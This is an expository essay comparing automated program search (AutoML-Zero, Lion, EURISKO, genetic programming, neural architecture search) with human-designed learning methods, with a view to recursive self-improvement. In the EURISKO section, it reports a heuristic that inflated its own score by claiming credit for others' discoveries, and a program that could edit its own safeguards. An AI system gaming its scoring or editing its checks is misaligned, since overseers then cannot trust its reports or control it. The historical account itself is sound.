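# Automated program search against human-designed machine learning methods: the track record and what it implies for recursive self-improvement

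## What program search is and how to judge it against human designs

Program search is the automated search for a computer program that scores well on a given measure. A computer generates many candidate programs, runs each one, and uses the scores to choose which ones to build on. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried it on many kinds of problems, including the design of programs that learn from data. Searching for learning programs is part of AutoML (automated machine learning), which automates choices that a practitioner would otherwise make by hand. The record is now long enough to ask how often the resulting programs were as good as the ones people wrote.

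Forecasters care about the answer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1966 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to one. Inventing learning methods is part of AI research, and program search is the oldest serious attempt to automate that part. People interpret its results differently. Lehman (2025), commenting on a learning rule that a computer had discovered, called the work an impressive step but not a sign that AI design will soon stop needing human guidance.

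### What there is to search for

A machine learning method has a model, a training rule and some way of handling data. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input (a photograph, say) into a prediction ("cat"). The training rule changes the weights in response to errors. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each step of its training usually begins by computing a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. Data handling covers which examples the model trains on and any changes made to them first, such as cropping or added noise. The method also has hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each step), that a person normally fixes before training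 begins.

Program search changes a program's instructions, whereas ordinary training only sets the weights. Most projects have searched for one part and kept the rest as people designed it. Architecture search, for example, looks for the layout of a neural network's layers and connections. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimizer and found one called Lion. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for all the parts at once. Each of their candidate programs had a Setup routine that initializes the memory, a Predict routine and a Learn routine.

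Someone has to choose the primitive operations for a program search. These are basic steps, such as adding two vectors, from which the computer assembles candidate programs. The search space is the set of all programs that the search could produce, so the choice of primitive operations and any limits on length or form determine in advance what it can find. The evaluator, also called the fitness function, is the automatic test that scores each candidate. For a learning program, this usually means training on one set of examples with the candidate's instructions and then measuring the error on examples held back from training. Koza and Poli explain in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* that a program's ingredients define the search space, while the fitness measure is how the human user communicates what the program is for.

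Most of the compute in program search goes to evaluating candidates. Training a large network for every candidate would take too much compute, so researchers use a proxy task, a small task that stands in for the large one. In the Lion project, a proxy took at most 20 minutes on a single chip, and the real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger. A high proxy score therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a candidate will do well on the large task.

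Searches also differ in where they start. AutoML-Zero's main experiments started from empty programs, while the Lion search started from AdamW, the human-designed optimizer that was already the standard choice. Starting from an existing human design is called a warm start. This matters when judging how much the search contributed, because part of the result's quality comes from the original design.

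### One cycle of regularized evolution

The procedure behind both AutoML-Zero and Lion is regularized evolution, which Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. It keeps a population of programs of fixed size, lined up by age. Suppose there are five, A to E from oldest to newest, with accuracies of 71, 64, 69, 62 and 66%. One cycle, in the order that AutoML-Zero follows, goes like this:

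1. Remove the oldest program. A goes, even though it has the best score.
2. Draw a few of the remaining programs at random, say B, D and E, and pick the best of them. That is E, with 66%. C would have been better, but the draw missed it.
3. Copy E. The original stays in the population.
4. Mutate the copy, meaning make a small random change to it, and call the result F. The evaluator scores F, and F joins the line as its newest member.

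The cycle then repeats thousands or millions of times. In AutoML-Zero, a mutation inserts or deletes one instruction, replaces all the instructions in one routine with random ones, or changes one argument of an instruction. Mutations are chosen without regard to whether they improve the program. The 2018 paper describes evolution as "random search plus selection". The size of the draw determines how strong the selection is, and a draw of one means no selection. At the end, the computer returns the best program it ever scored, so it returns A if nothing beats it.

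Real and colleagues suggest that removing the oldest program works better than removing the worst because it limits the effect of luck. Training involves chance, so the same design trained twice gets two different scores. If only the worst programs are removed, a mediocre program with one lucky score can stay in the population for the whole run and fill it with its descendants. When the oldest are removed instead, a design survives only by being copied, and each copy is trained and scored again. This explanation is a conjecture, but removing the oldest also worked better in an artificial search space they built, where noisy scores were the only difficulty.

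Genetic programming, the older family of methods that evolves a population of programs by keeping the better ones, relies on crossover as well as mutation. Crossover takes two parent programs, cuts a random piece out of each and swaps the pieces. Koza and Poli give a small example in which the target is the formula x² + x + 1 and the parents are (x + 1) − 0 and x·x + 1. Swapping (x + 1) from the first parent with the first x in the second produces (x + 1)·x + 1, which multiplies out to the target. The other child is x − 0, or just x, which is useless. Koza and Poli admit that the example is contrived, but it shows the hope behind crossover, that good fragments from different parents will combine into a better program. In the runs they describe as typical, crossover produces about 90% of new programs and mutation about 1%. Regularized evolution doesn't use crossover, and when the AutoML-Zero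 team tried a preliminary version of it, it did not help.

### How large the space is

Chen and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of possible programs:

N = f^l × v^(a × l)

Here f is the number of functions (primitive operations), l is the number of statements in the program, v is the number of variables and a is the average number of arguments per function. Each of the l statements needs a function, which gives f^l combinations, and each of the a × l argument slots takes one of the v variables.

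The Lion search used 45 functions and gave each optimizer five variables: the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two slots for remembering past steps. If each function takes two arguments, there are 45^8 × 5^16, or about 2.6 × 10^24, possible programs of eight statements, which is one statement fewer than AdamW needs in the same notation. AutoML-Zero's software could test up to 10,000 very small programs per second on one processor core. At that rate, ten thousand cores would need around 800 million years to test them all. Each additional statement multiplies the number of programs by 45 × 25, or 1,125.

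The formula leaves out numerical constants, which make the true space infinite. It also overcounts, because many programs that look different do the same thing. Late in the Lion searches, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output, and about 89% of new candidates duplicated earlier ones. These figures describe evolved programs, not the whole space, so they can't be used to correct the count. But even a thousandfold reduction from 10^24 would leave 10^21 programs, a space not noticeably easier to search by hand or by luck.

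The size of the search space is a problem because good programs can be extremely rare. Chen and colleagues scored more than two million random programs on a low-compute proxy task, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

### The random-search baseline

Good designs are much easier to find in other search spaces. If people have filled a space with good designs, almost any procedure will find one, so a good result doesn't show that the procedure is good. To check, researchers can compare the result with a random-search baseline, which is the best result from candidates drawn at random from the same space using the same compute. The procedure deserves credit only for its improvement over that baseline, and the people who built the space deserve credit for the rest.

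For some years, architecture search lacked a proper version of this check. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, supplied one by drawing network layouts at random and abandoning the unpromising ones early in training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled images, the resulting network had a test error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method of the time. DARTS, a stronger method, still beat this baseline, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. The check apparently did not become standard practice. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran a similar one on searches in which a language model writes the candidates. In each of the four domains they tried, at least one of two very simple sampling schemes matched or beat a purpose-built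 system.

### Four tests of matching people

Claims that a search has "matched" human designers vary in strength. Koza and Poli list eight criteria for calling a result "human-competitive", and a result needs to meet only one. One criterion is equalling something that was considered an achievement when it was first discovered, so reinventing an old device qualifies. This standard is fair for some purposes, but it groups results with quite different implications for AI research. It is more useful to distinguish four tests: whether the search rediscovered a known method, beat an equally tuned baseline, set a record on a standard benchmark, or produced a method that people adopted in practice.

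Rediscovery shows that the search space contains a good method and that the search can reach it. The more help the search had, the less significant this is. AutoML-Zero rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, but in that experiment the researchers had allowed only the operations that a small neural network uses and had fixed the program's length to that of the known solution. Rediscovery alone also cannot show that program search outperforms human design, because a faithful copy of a known method can only match its performance.

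A program found by search should be credited with beating a human-designed method only if the hyperparameters of both were tuned with equal care. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made training a small language model up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe. Several new optimizers had been advertised as twice as fast as AdamW, but none of the ten alternatives in the study was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW. Using the same settings for both optimizers can also make a comparison unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

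A discovered program can also win a fair comparison against a modest baseline. In a less restricted experiment, AutoML-Zero's best program reached 84.06% accuracy at telling pairs of CIFAR-10 image classes apart, against 82.22% for a two-layer neural network. The comparison was unusually careful, since the researchers tuned the network with as much compute as the whole discovery took. But the search space could not express convolution, which the best image classifiers of the day relied on, so the search could not have set an accuracy record.

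A program found by search can set a benchmark record without beating human designs in a fair comparison, because benchmark tables compare whole systems, including their training tricks. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) measured the effects of training procedure and search separately. On CIFAR-10, going from the simplest training procedure to the most advanced one raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the best search method improved on random sampling by 0.69 percentage points.

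In one clear case, a machine-designed architecture lost its lead over human designs when both were tuned equally. In 2016 an architecture search produced a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text word by word. The cell scored 62.4 on Penn Treebank, the dataset that had guided the search, and beat the earlier human designs. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, then tuned that cell and the LSTM, a human design from 1997, with the same automatic tuner and the same number of weights. The searched cell improved to 59.7, but the best LSTM scored 58.3. That LSTM had four layers and the searched cell had one. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, which is a tie given the noise. The result is therefore somewhere between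 a draw and a narrow win for the human design.

Adoption is the only test that inventors cannot run themselves, because other people have to decide that the method is worth switching to. Mostly they have not. Wen and colleagues note that large language-model projects kept using AdamW despite the speedups published for other optimizers. The one notable exception was the Kimi K2 model, whose developers used a variant of the human-designed optimizer Muon. A method can also be adopted without being faster. In the same tuned comparison, Lion only kept pace with AdamW and was at worst about 5% slower, but it needs less memory, and Google has used it in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

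## EURISKO and genetic programming

In 1976 Douglas Lenat finished a doctoral thesis at Stanford University on AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts. It started from set theory, the study of collections of objects. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat supplied 115 concepts, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to try a more general version of any concept with few examples.

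Each concept's definition was a small program in Lisp, a language that makes it easy for one program to edit another. The definition took an object and returned "true" if the object fell under the concept. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), gives the example of a set of sets. In simplified notation its definition is:

(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))

This checks that s is a set and that every element of s is a set too. To generalize the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List":

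(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))

AM then treated the new code as the definition of a meaningful concept and searched for examples of it and conjectures about it. Other edits composed two functions, dropped an argument or removed a recursion. The heuristics chose what to edit and rated how interesting the result was, so the evaluator was a collection of Lenat's judgments about good mathematics.

AM derived the natural numbers from sets, and addition, multiplication and exponentiation from union. It found divisors by reversing multiplication, then used a heuristic about extreme cases to find numbers with only two divisors, the primes. It also produced versions of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and of the theorem that every number factors into primes in only one way. Mathematicians already knew all of this, so these results pass only the test of rediscovery.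 Lenat later discounted some of this work because AM had started with bags, collections that can hold the same thing more than once, which are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

After about 200 discoveries, AM's results got worse. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that AM turned to concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought the problem was the heuristics, which he had written for sets, not numbers. He added some for numbers, and the share of good concepts rose slightly.

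### Heuristics about heuristics

If AM needed new heuristics whenever it reached new territory, the obvious remedy was to have the program search for those as well. EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976, stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that a heuristic could edit other heuristics. One episode that Lenat describes went like this:

1. A heuristic called H12 had a good record. Another heuristic advised trying to generalize anything that had often succeeded, so EURISKO put that task on its list.
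2. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant, made of several conditions joined by AND. EURISKO replaced the AND with OR and saved the result as a new heuristic.
3. The new heuristic passed its quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in the condition of a heuristic. Each got only some chance of being followed, and the program kept records of how it did. That one and a variant of another became permanent.

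It took Lenat years to get this far. He first tried applying AM's heuristics to each other, and the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, each often more than a page of Lisp, and a random edit to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Lenat gradually split the two parts into dozens of labelled slots, one for each kind of condition or action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce a high proportion of usable heuristics.

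EURISKO also had access to its own scoring system. One new heuristic quickly reached a score of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard, he had to put a small core of the program out of their reach. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. The problem ended when EURISKO applied the rule, because the rule itself was among the first heuristics deleted.

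EURISKO had little success at improving itself. Lenat stored its control procedure as editable concepts so that the program could revise it, but he reports that the revisions always introduced bugs. EURISKO did a little better with small substitutions. Lisp has two equality tests, one fast and strict, the other slower and more permissive, and EURISKO searched its own code for places to swap one for the other. Most swaps were useless or harmful, but a few made the program faster.

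### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO is known mainly for its use in a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, so there are around 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ones. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 Traveller concepts by hand, gave EURISKO a reasonable starting fleet and had it simulate battles. After each battle, it looked for design rules that would have favoured the winner and used them to guide the next changes.

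According to Johnson, the search took about 10,000 battles; Lenat put the processor time at 1,300 hours. The program ran mostly at night, and each morning Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them.

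Lenat's starting fleet had 20 large ships, each with one huge gun, much like the fleets that most other entrants brought in 1981. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and believed that such a fleet was best. EURISKO's winning fleet owed little to this starting design. It had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5. The enemy could not sustain losses at that rate, and after a few more exchanges it had no ships left while EURISKO had 46.

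EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

These wins are good evidence that a search can beat experienced people at a design task. They also depended on a simulator that applied the same rules as the tournament, so a fleet that won in simulation was very likely to win in San Mateo. Searches for learning methods rarely have a proxy task that matches the real one this closely. Lenat also acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval design. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit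 left 100, which was still enough. The name-adding heuristic exploited EURISKO's own scoring in the same way. Exploiting loopholes is a legitimate way to win a war game, but in a search for a learning method it produces a program that does well only on the benchmark.

The other applications were less striking. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic for set theory or number theory. Chip design went better. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report novel designs for three-dimensional circuits from three experiments. Lenat says that this work took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, and that roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

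### Why AM worked and then stopped working

Lenat came to think that AM's success had been partly a fluke. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, and many elementary mathematical ideas are very short programs in it. When useful concepts are common among short programs, even blind edits to one program will often produce another useful concept. In Lenat's account, AM was wandering among small Lisp programs when it seemed to be exploring mathematics. As it built concepts on top of concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits stopped working. Lisp has no special affinity with heuristics, so the method that had worked on numbers failed on heuristics until Lenat designed a new language of slots.

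Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), developed this into a general argument about representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. They conceded that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than Lenat expected. Their argument has held up well, and it makes it harder to credit AM with the discoveries. If much of AM's success came from the choice of language, the credit belongs largely to whoever chose the language. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws this conclusion about AM and asks for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, before anyone concludes that a program has enlarged its own stock of ideas.

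Lenat published neither a random-search baseline for the Traveller fleets nor a run without his morning interventions. His closest substitute is a remark, given without figures, that in a simulation of evolving animals, progress was rapid when heuristics guided the mutations and almost absent when mutations were random.

Other researchers complained about this at the time. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticized the habit in artificial intelligence of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating what theory they embody, and used Lenat's program as their example. They wrote that AM performed impressively but that its techniques were "somewhat obscure". Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out what caused it. Haase (1987), in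 *Discovery Systems*, credited Lenat with trying to explain his program's failures when most projects were simply abandoned, but noted that the generation of automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

Lenat did not release EURISKO's code, so for decades nobody else could check his results. *Let's reimplement EURISKO! (2009)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that no one had confirmed them or could work out the program's main loop from the papers. By then EURISKO had become an example in a debate between the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about self-improving AI.

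The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death, when a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for file names mentioned in the AM thesis and found both programs in a public archive of old Stanford files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* explains that a password had protected the files while Lenat was alive. AM may need some reconstruction because one file is much newer than the rest, as white-flame warns in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. Another programmer got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and seveno4 gives instructions in *EURISKO* for compiling and starting it but reports no results. The tournament wins are on record, but we still rely on Lenat's word for how much the program contributed to them.

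### Koza's human-competitive results

Lenat says that few of EURISKO's very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, ever produced anything useful, and he preferred specific heuristics. John Koza, also at Stanford, took the opposite approach with genetic programming. It uses little knowledge of the problem beyond the primitive operations and the fitness measure, and relies on large populations and a great deal of computing. *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2008) states that the method now "routinely delivers" human-competitive results in automated design.

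By his criteria, a result is human-competitive if it does any one of the following:

- matches or improves on a patented invention, or could earn a patent today;
- equals a result that once appeared as new in a peer-reviewed journal;
- equals a result in an archive kept by an international panel of experts;
- merits publication as new science, regardless of how it came about;
- equals the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people had made steady progress;
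- equals something that counted as an achievement when it was first discovered;
- solves a problem of indisputable difficulty;
- wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition with people or with programs they wrote.

EURISKO's fleets would have met the last criterion easily.

In 2003 Koza and his co-workers counted 36 human-competitive results in their book *Genetic Programming IV*. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) reports at least 76. Most of the early results were in engineering. Among the first 31 entries in the 2010 table, 16 are electrical circuits and 4 concern controllers, the devices that keep a machine at a desired speed or temperature. Many are rediscoveries, including a filter that George Campbell patented in 1917 and a controller patented in 1939. Others were new, including a set of rules for tuning controllers that outperformed the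 standard human rules and was patented in 2005.

None of those entries is a new method of training a model. The closest are programs that make predictions, such as which segments of a protein lie inside a cell membrane. These programs are comparable to trained networks, because they are the products of a learning method, genetic programming, that people designed. So Koza's results show that search can match human engineers, but not that it can match human designers of learning methods.

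The Humies, an annual competition held since 2004, reward human-competitive results from genetic programming and related techniques. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) lists the 42 winners from the first ten years, 22 of which used genetic programming. The winners include an antenna, optical lenses, quantum algorithms, repairs to faulty software and strategies for the card game FreeCell. By my reading of the categories, only five were classification tasks. Twenty-nine winners qualified as publishable new science, but only nine qualified by competing against people or programs written by people.

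At least one Humie winner was compared against a serious baseline. Mathematicians had spent decades looking for short formulas, called terms, that represent certain functions in finite algebras. Exhaustive and random search took astronomical amounts of time, while a general construction was quick but produced astronomically long formulas. Genetic programming beat every earlier method in either time or length by several orders of magnitude, and the work later led to new mathematical theory. The search clearly deserves credit for this result, since random sampling from the same space had failed. Two of the paper's authors, Spector and Sipper, had won eight Humies between them, including Spector's for this work, so they are not neutral judges of the field, but this comparison does not depend on their judgment.

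### Did the results grow with computing power?

Koza argued in a 2010 paper that the number and complexity of the results had grown broadly in line with computing power. He predicted that faster and more parallel computers would bring a growing flow of more impressive results.

Koza's own counts suggest a fairly weak relationship between computing power and the number of results. His total roughly doubled between 2003 and 2010, while computing power grew about elevenfold if it doubled every two years, as Moore's law is usually taken to mean. This test is crude because it ignores how intricate the results were, and Koza's list may be incomplete. The Humies are also inconclusive. There were 14 winners in 2004 and 2005 and 9 from 2011 to 2013, but the number of prizes depends on the judges as well as the entries.

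Computing power kept growing after 2010 and machine learning improved enormously, but most of the added computing power went into training neural networks with gradient-based methods, while people designed the networks and the training rules. Koza was right that more computing power would make automatic methods more impressive, but genetic programming was not the main beneficiary.

The paper's other observations have held up better. Many of the successful searches used representations that engineers in the field already used, such as circuit diagrams. This fits Lenat's conclusion about AM, and it means that humans again contributed partly by choosing the search space.

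### Comparisons on standard tasks

A list of successes does not show how often a method fails, so later researchers built shared benchmarks. Within machine learning, genetic programming has done best at symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of data. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced SRBench, which compared 14 symbolic regression methods with 7 other machine learning methods on 252 problems.

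For 122 of the problems, nobody knew a correct formula, and the methods were scored on how accurately they predicted data held back from training. They included gradient boosting, a very strong method for data in tables that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A genetic programming system called Operon came first in accuracy, and its formulas were far smaller than the boosted models. The best systems combined evolution with conventional ways of fitting the numerical constants, or with more informative ways of choosing which pieces of a formula to change. The other 130 problems had a known formula to recover, and when the data were noisy, several quite different approaches did about equally well.

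This was a win over strong baselines, although on modest tables of data and not on images or text. It has not led to dominance, since *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench and found that no single method was best across all the datasets.

Genetic programming has done worse at writing ordinary programs. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a benchmark, now called PSB1, of 29 exercises from introductory programming courses. A system must work out each program from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Their genetic programming system, PushGP, solved 22 of the 29 in at least one run. Helmuth and Peter Kelly published PSB2, a set of 25 harder exercises, in 2021, and PushGP solved about half. It failed on many of these first-year exercises despite decades of growth in computing power since Koza's first experiments.

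*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2022) compared published genetic programming results on these two benchmarks with those of GitHub Copilot, a language-model assistant that writes code from an English description. The two approaches solved similar numbers of problems. But the comparison was uneven, since Copilot was given a description and may have been trained on similar exercises, while genetic programming had to work from a large set of examples. Copilot was much more practical because it answered almost at once, whereas genetic programming was slow and often produced bloated code that was hard to read.

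Those scores are now outdated. The language models of 2026 write and maintain large pieces of software, and genetic programming has produced nothing comparable. It is still a good way to find a compact formula that fits a table of data.

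## Neural architecture search

Genetic programming had little part in the rise of neural networks, but researchers soon began using automated search to design the networks. By the mid-2010s, much of the progress in image recognition came from people inventing new layouts, with more layers, different kinds of layer or new connections between them. This work took expertise and a lot of trial and error, but each trial could be scored by a single number, the accuracy of the trained network, which made the task a natural candidate for program search. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) traces the modern revival of the idea to Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google.

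### A controller that proposes networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of image classifiers. Most layers in such a classifier are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. For each layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters, how many filters to use and which earlier layers to take input from. It drew each choice at random, with probabilities that depended on the choices it had already made. Each description then went through three steps:

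1. The computer built the network and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through 45,000 images.
2. It measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images and cubed it to get the reward, R. Cubing magnifies differences near the top, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.
3. It subtracted b, a running average of earlier rewards, and changed the controller's weights in proportion to this quantity:

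(R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is choice number t in the description, P is the probability that the controller gave it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the controller's weights. The update makes every choice in a network's description more likely if the network does better than average, and less likely if it does worse. Because the rule doesn't separate the effects of individual choices, a bad filter size in a good network also becomes more likely. Such mistakes average out only over many networks, and Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800.

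The search ran on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most neural network training. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that it took 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one chip running for a day). The 2023 survey gives two weeks, which would halve that total.

The controller's best design had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10's test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error to 3.65%. They treated a DenseNet with 3.74% error as the nearest human design, but a newer DenseNet had reached 3.46% with about a third fewer weights than the controller's network. I would call that a draw at best. Zoph and Le also helped the search by deciding where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarizing each small patch, and by tuning the winner's training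 settings afterwards. They compared the controller with random search only in the other half of the project, the design of a recurrent cell, and there the controller did better. A well-tuned LSTM later outperformed that cell.

### Searching for a cell

Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed by fixing the overall stack by hand and searching only for its repeating unit, the cell. They took this approach because human-designed classifiers tend to repeat one motif many times. The search produced two cells, a normal one that keeps the image the same size and a reduction cell that halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs from the outputs available so far, picks an operation to apply to each, and either adds the two results or joins them. The team chose the 13 available operations because they were common in published networks.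 Because the same cell works in a network of any size, the team could search with small networks on CIFAR-10 and then stack more copies of the best cells for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

The search that produced NASNet used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. On CIFAR-10, NASNet's largest version had an error of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the best human design. On ImageNet, NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy, against 81.5% for the best published human design, but SENet, a human design that was then unpublished, also reached 82.7%. NASNet used 24 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with SENet's 42 billion. Its lead in accuracy was clearest among networks small enough for phones, where it scored 74.0% and the best human design scored 70.9% with about the same computation. Zoph and colleagues also introduced a new training technique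 that could have inflated NASNet's accuracy, but Real and colleagues estimated that it added only 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet.

Real and colleagues kept this search space and replaced the controller with regularized evolution. Each mutation either rewired one input of a block or swapped one operation for another. Each run trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The best design became AmoebaNet-A, which scored 82.8% on ImageNet at NASNet's size and a record 83.9% when enlarged to 469 million weights. Real and colleagues call it the first evolved classifier to surpass hand designs, but they left SENet out of the comparison because its makers had tested it on a different version of ImageNet. AmoebaNet-A ties SENet at ordinary size, and the enlarged version that set the record has three times as many weights as SENet.

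Their comparison of the search procedures is more informative. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in roughly half the time the controller took, but both ended at about the same accuracy, and both beat random search.

### Sharing weights and scaling up

These searches used so much compute mainly because they trained every candidate from scratch and threw the weights away. Weight sharing avoids this by putting all the candidates inside one large network, so candidates with an operation in common use the same weights for it. ENAS combined weight sharing with a controller and needed about half a GPU-day per search.

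Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and did away with separate candidates during the search. On each connection in the cell, all eight permitted operations run at once, and the network uses a weighted mixture of their outputs:

mixture(x) = Σ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′)

Each operation o has an adjustable score α, and the formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Since a small change in a score causes a small change in the output, gradient descent can train the scores just as it trains weights. DARTS alternates between adjusting the scores to reduce the error on held-out images and adjusting the weights to reduce the error on training images. At the end it keeps the strongest operation on each connection and the two strongest connections into each node, then trains the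 resulting network from scratch.

DARTS reached 2.76% error on CIFAR-10 using about 5 GPU-days of search, including the time spent choosing among four runs. AmoebaNet-B, which is related to AmoebaNet-A, reached 2.55%, but its search took about 600 times as much GPU time.

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, combined a search with a scaling rule that they worked out themselves. Their search maximized

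accuracy × (F / T)^−0.07

where F is the number of arithmetic operations per image and T is a target of 400 million. Under this formula, a network that doubles its computation has to raise its accuracy by about 5%, say from 74% to 77.7%, to come out even. The winner, EfficientNet-B0, scored 77.1% on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a standard human design, had 76.0% with five times the weights and more than ten times the computation.

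To get larger networks, Tan and Le repeatedly multiplied the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15, roughly doubling the computation each time. The largest version reached 84.3%, which matched the record held by an enlarged AmoebaNet but used 8.4 times fewer weights. This is the most impressive result in this line of work, but a good deal of it came from human design. People had designed the main building block and the SENet component that Tan and Le added to it, and the scaling rule also improved human-designed networks.

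### The random controls

Li and Talwalkar pointed out that the published comparisons with random search had been weak. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS paper had tried one random network and the DARTS paper 24. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 700 with a similar amount of compute by training each one briefly, keeping the best quarter, training those for four times as long, and repeating. The chosen network's best error in ten training runs was 2.85%, which beat the published ENAS result, but its average was 3.03%. Early stopping therefore seems to have brought random search close to ENAS but not clearly past it.

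Li and Talwalkar's second control kept weight sharing but sampled layouts at random. For each small batch of training images, it drew a random layout and updated only the shared weights that the layout used. It then scored thousands of random layouts with those weights and picked the best. Its average error was 2.85%, against 2.78% in their rerun of DARTS. On Penn Treebank, its perplexity of 55.5 was slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS and was a record for searched cells, though a human-designed LSTM variant had already reached 54.4.

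| Network on CIFAR-10 | Designer | GPU-days of search | Weights (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | people | – | 25.6 | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le's network | search | 22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| Shake-Shake | people | – | 26.2 | 2.56% |
| PyramidNet | people | – | 26 | 2.31% (best run) |
| NASNet-A, large | search | 2,000 | 27.6 | 2.40% |
| NASNet-A, small | search | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
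| AmoebaNet-B | search | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| DARTS | search | 5 | 3.3 | 2.76% |
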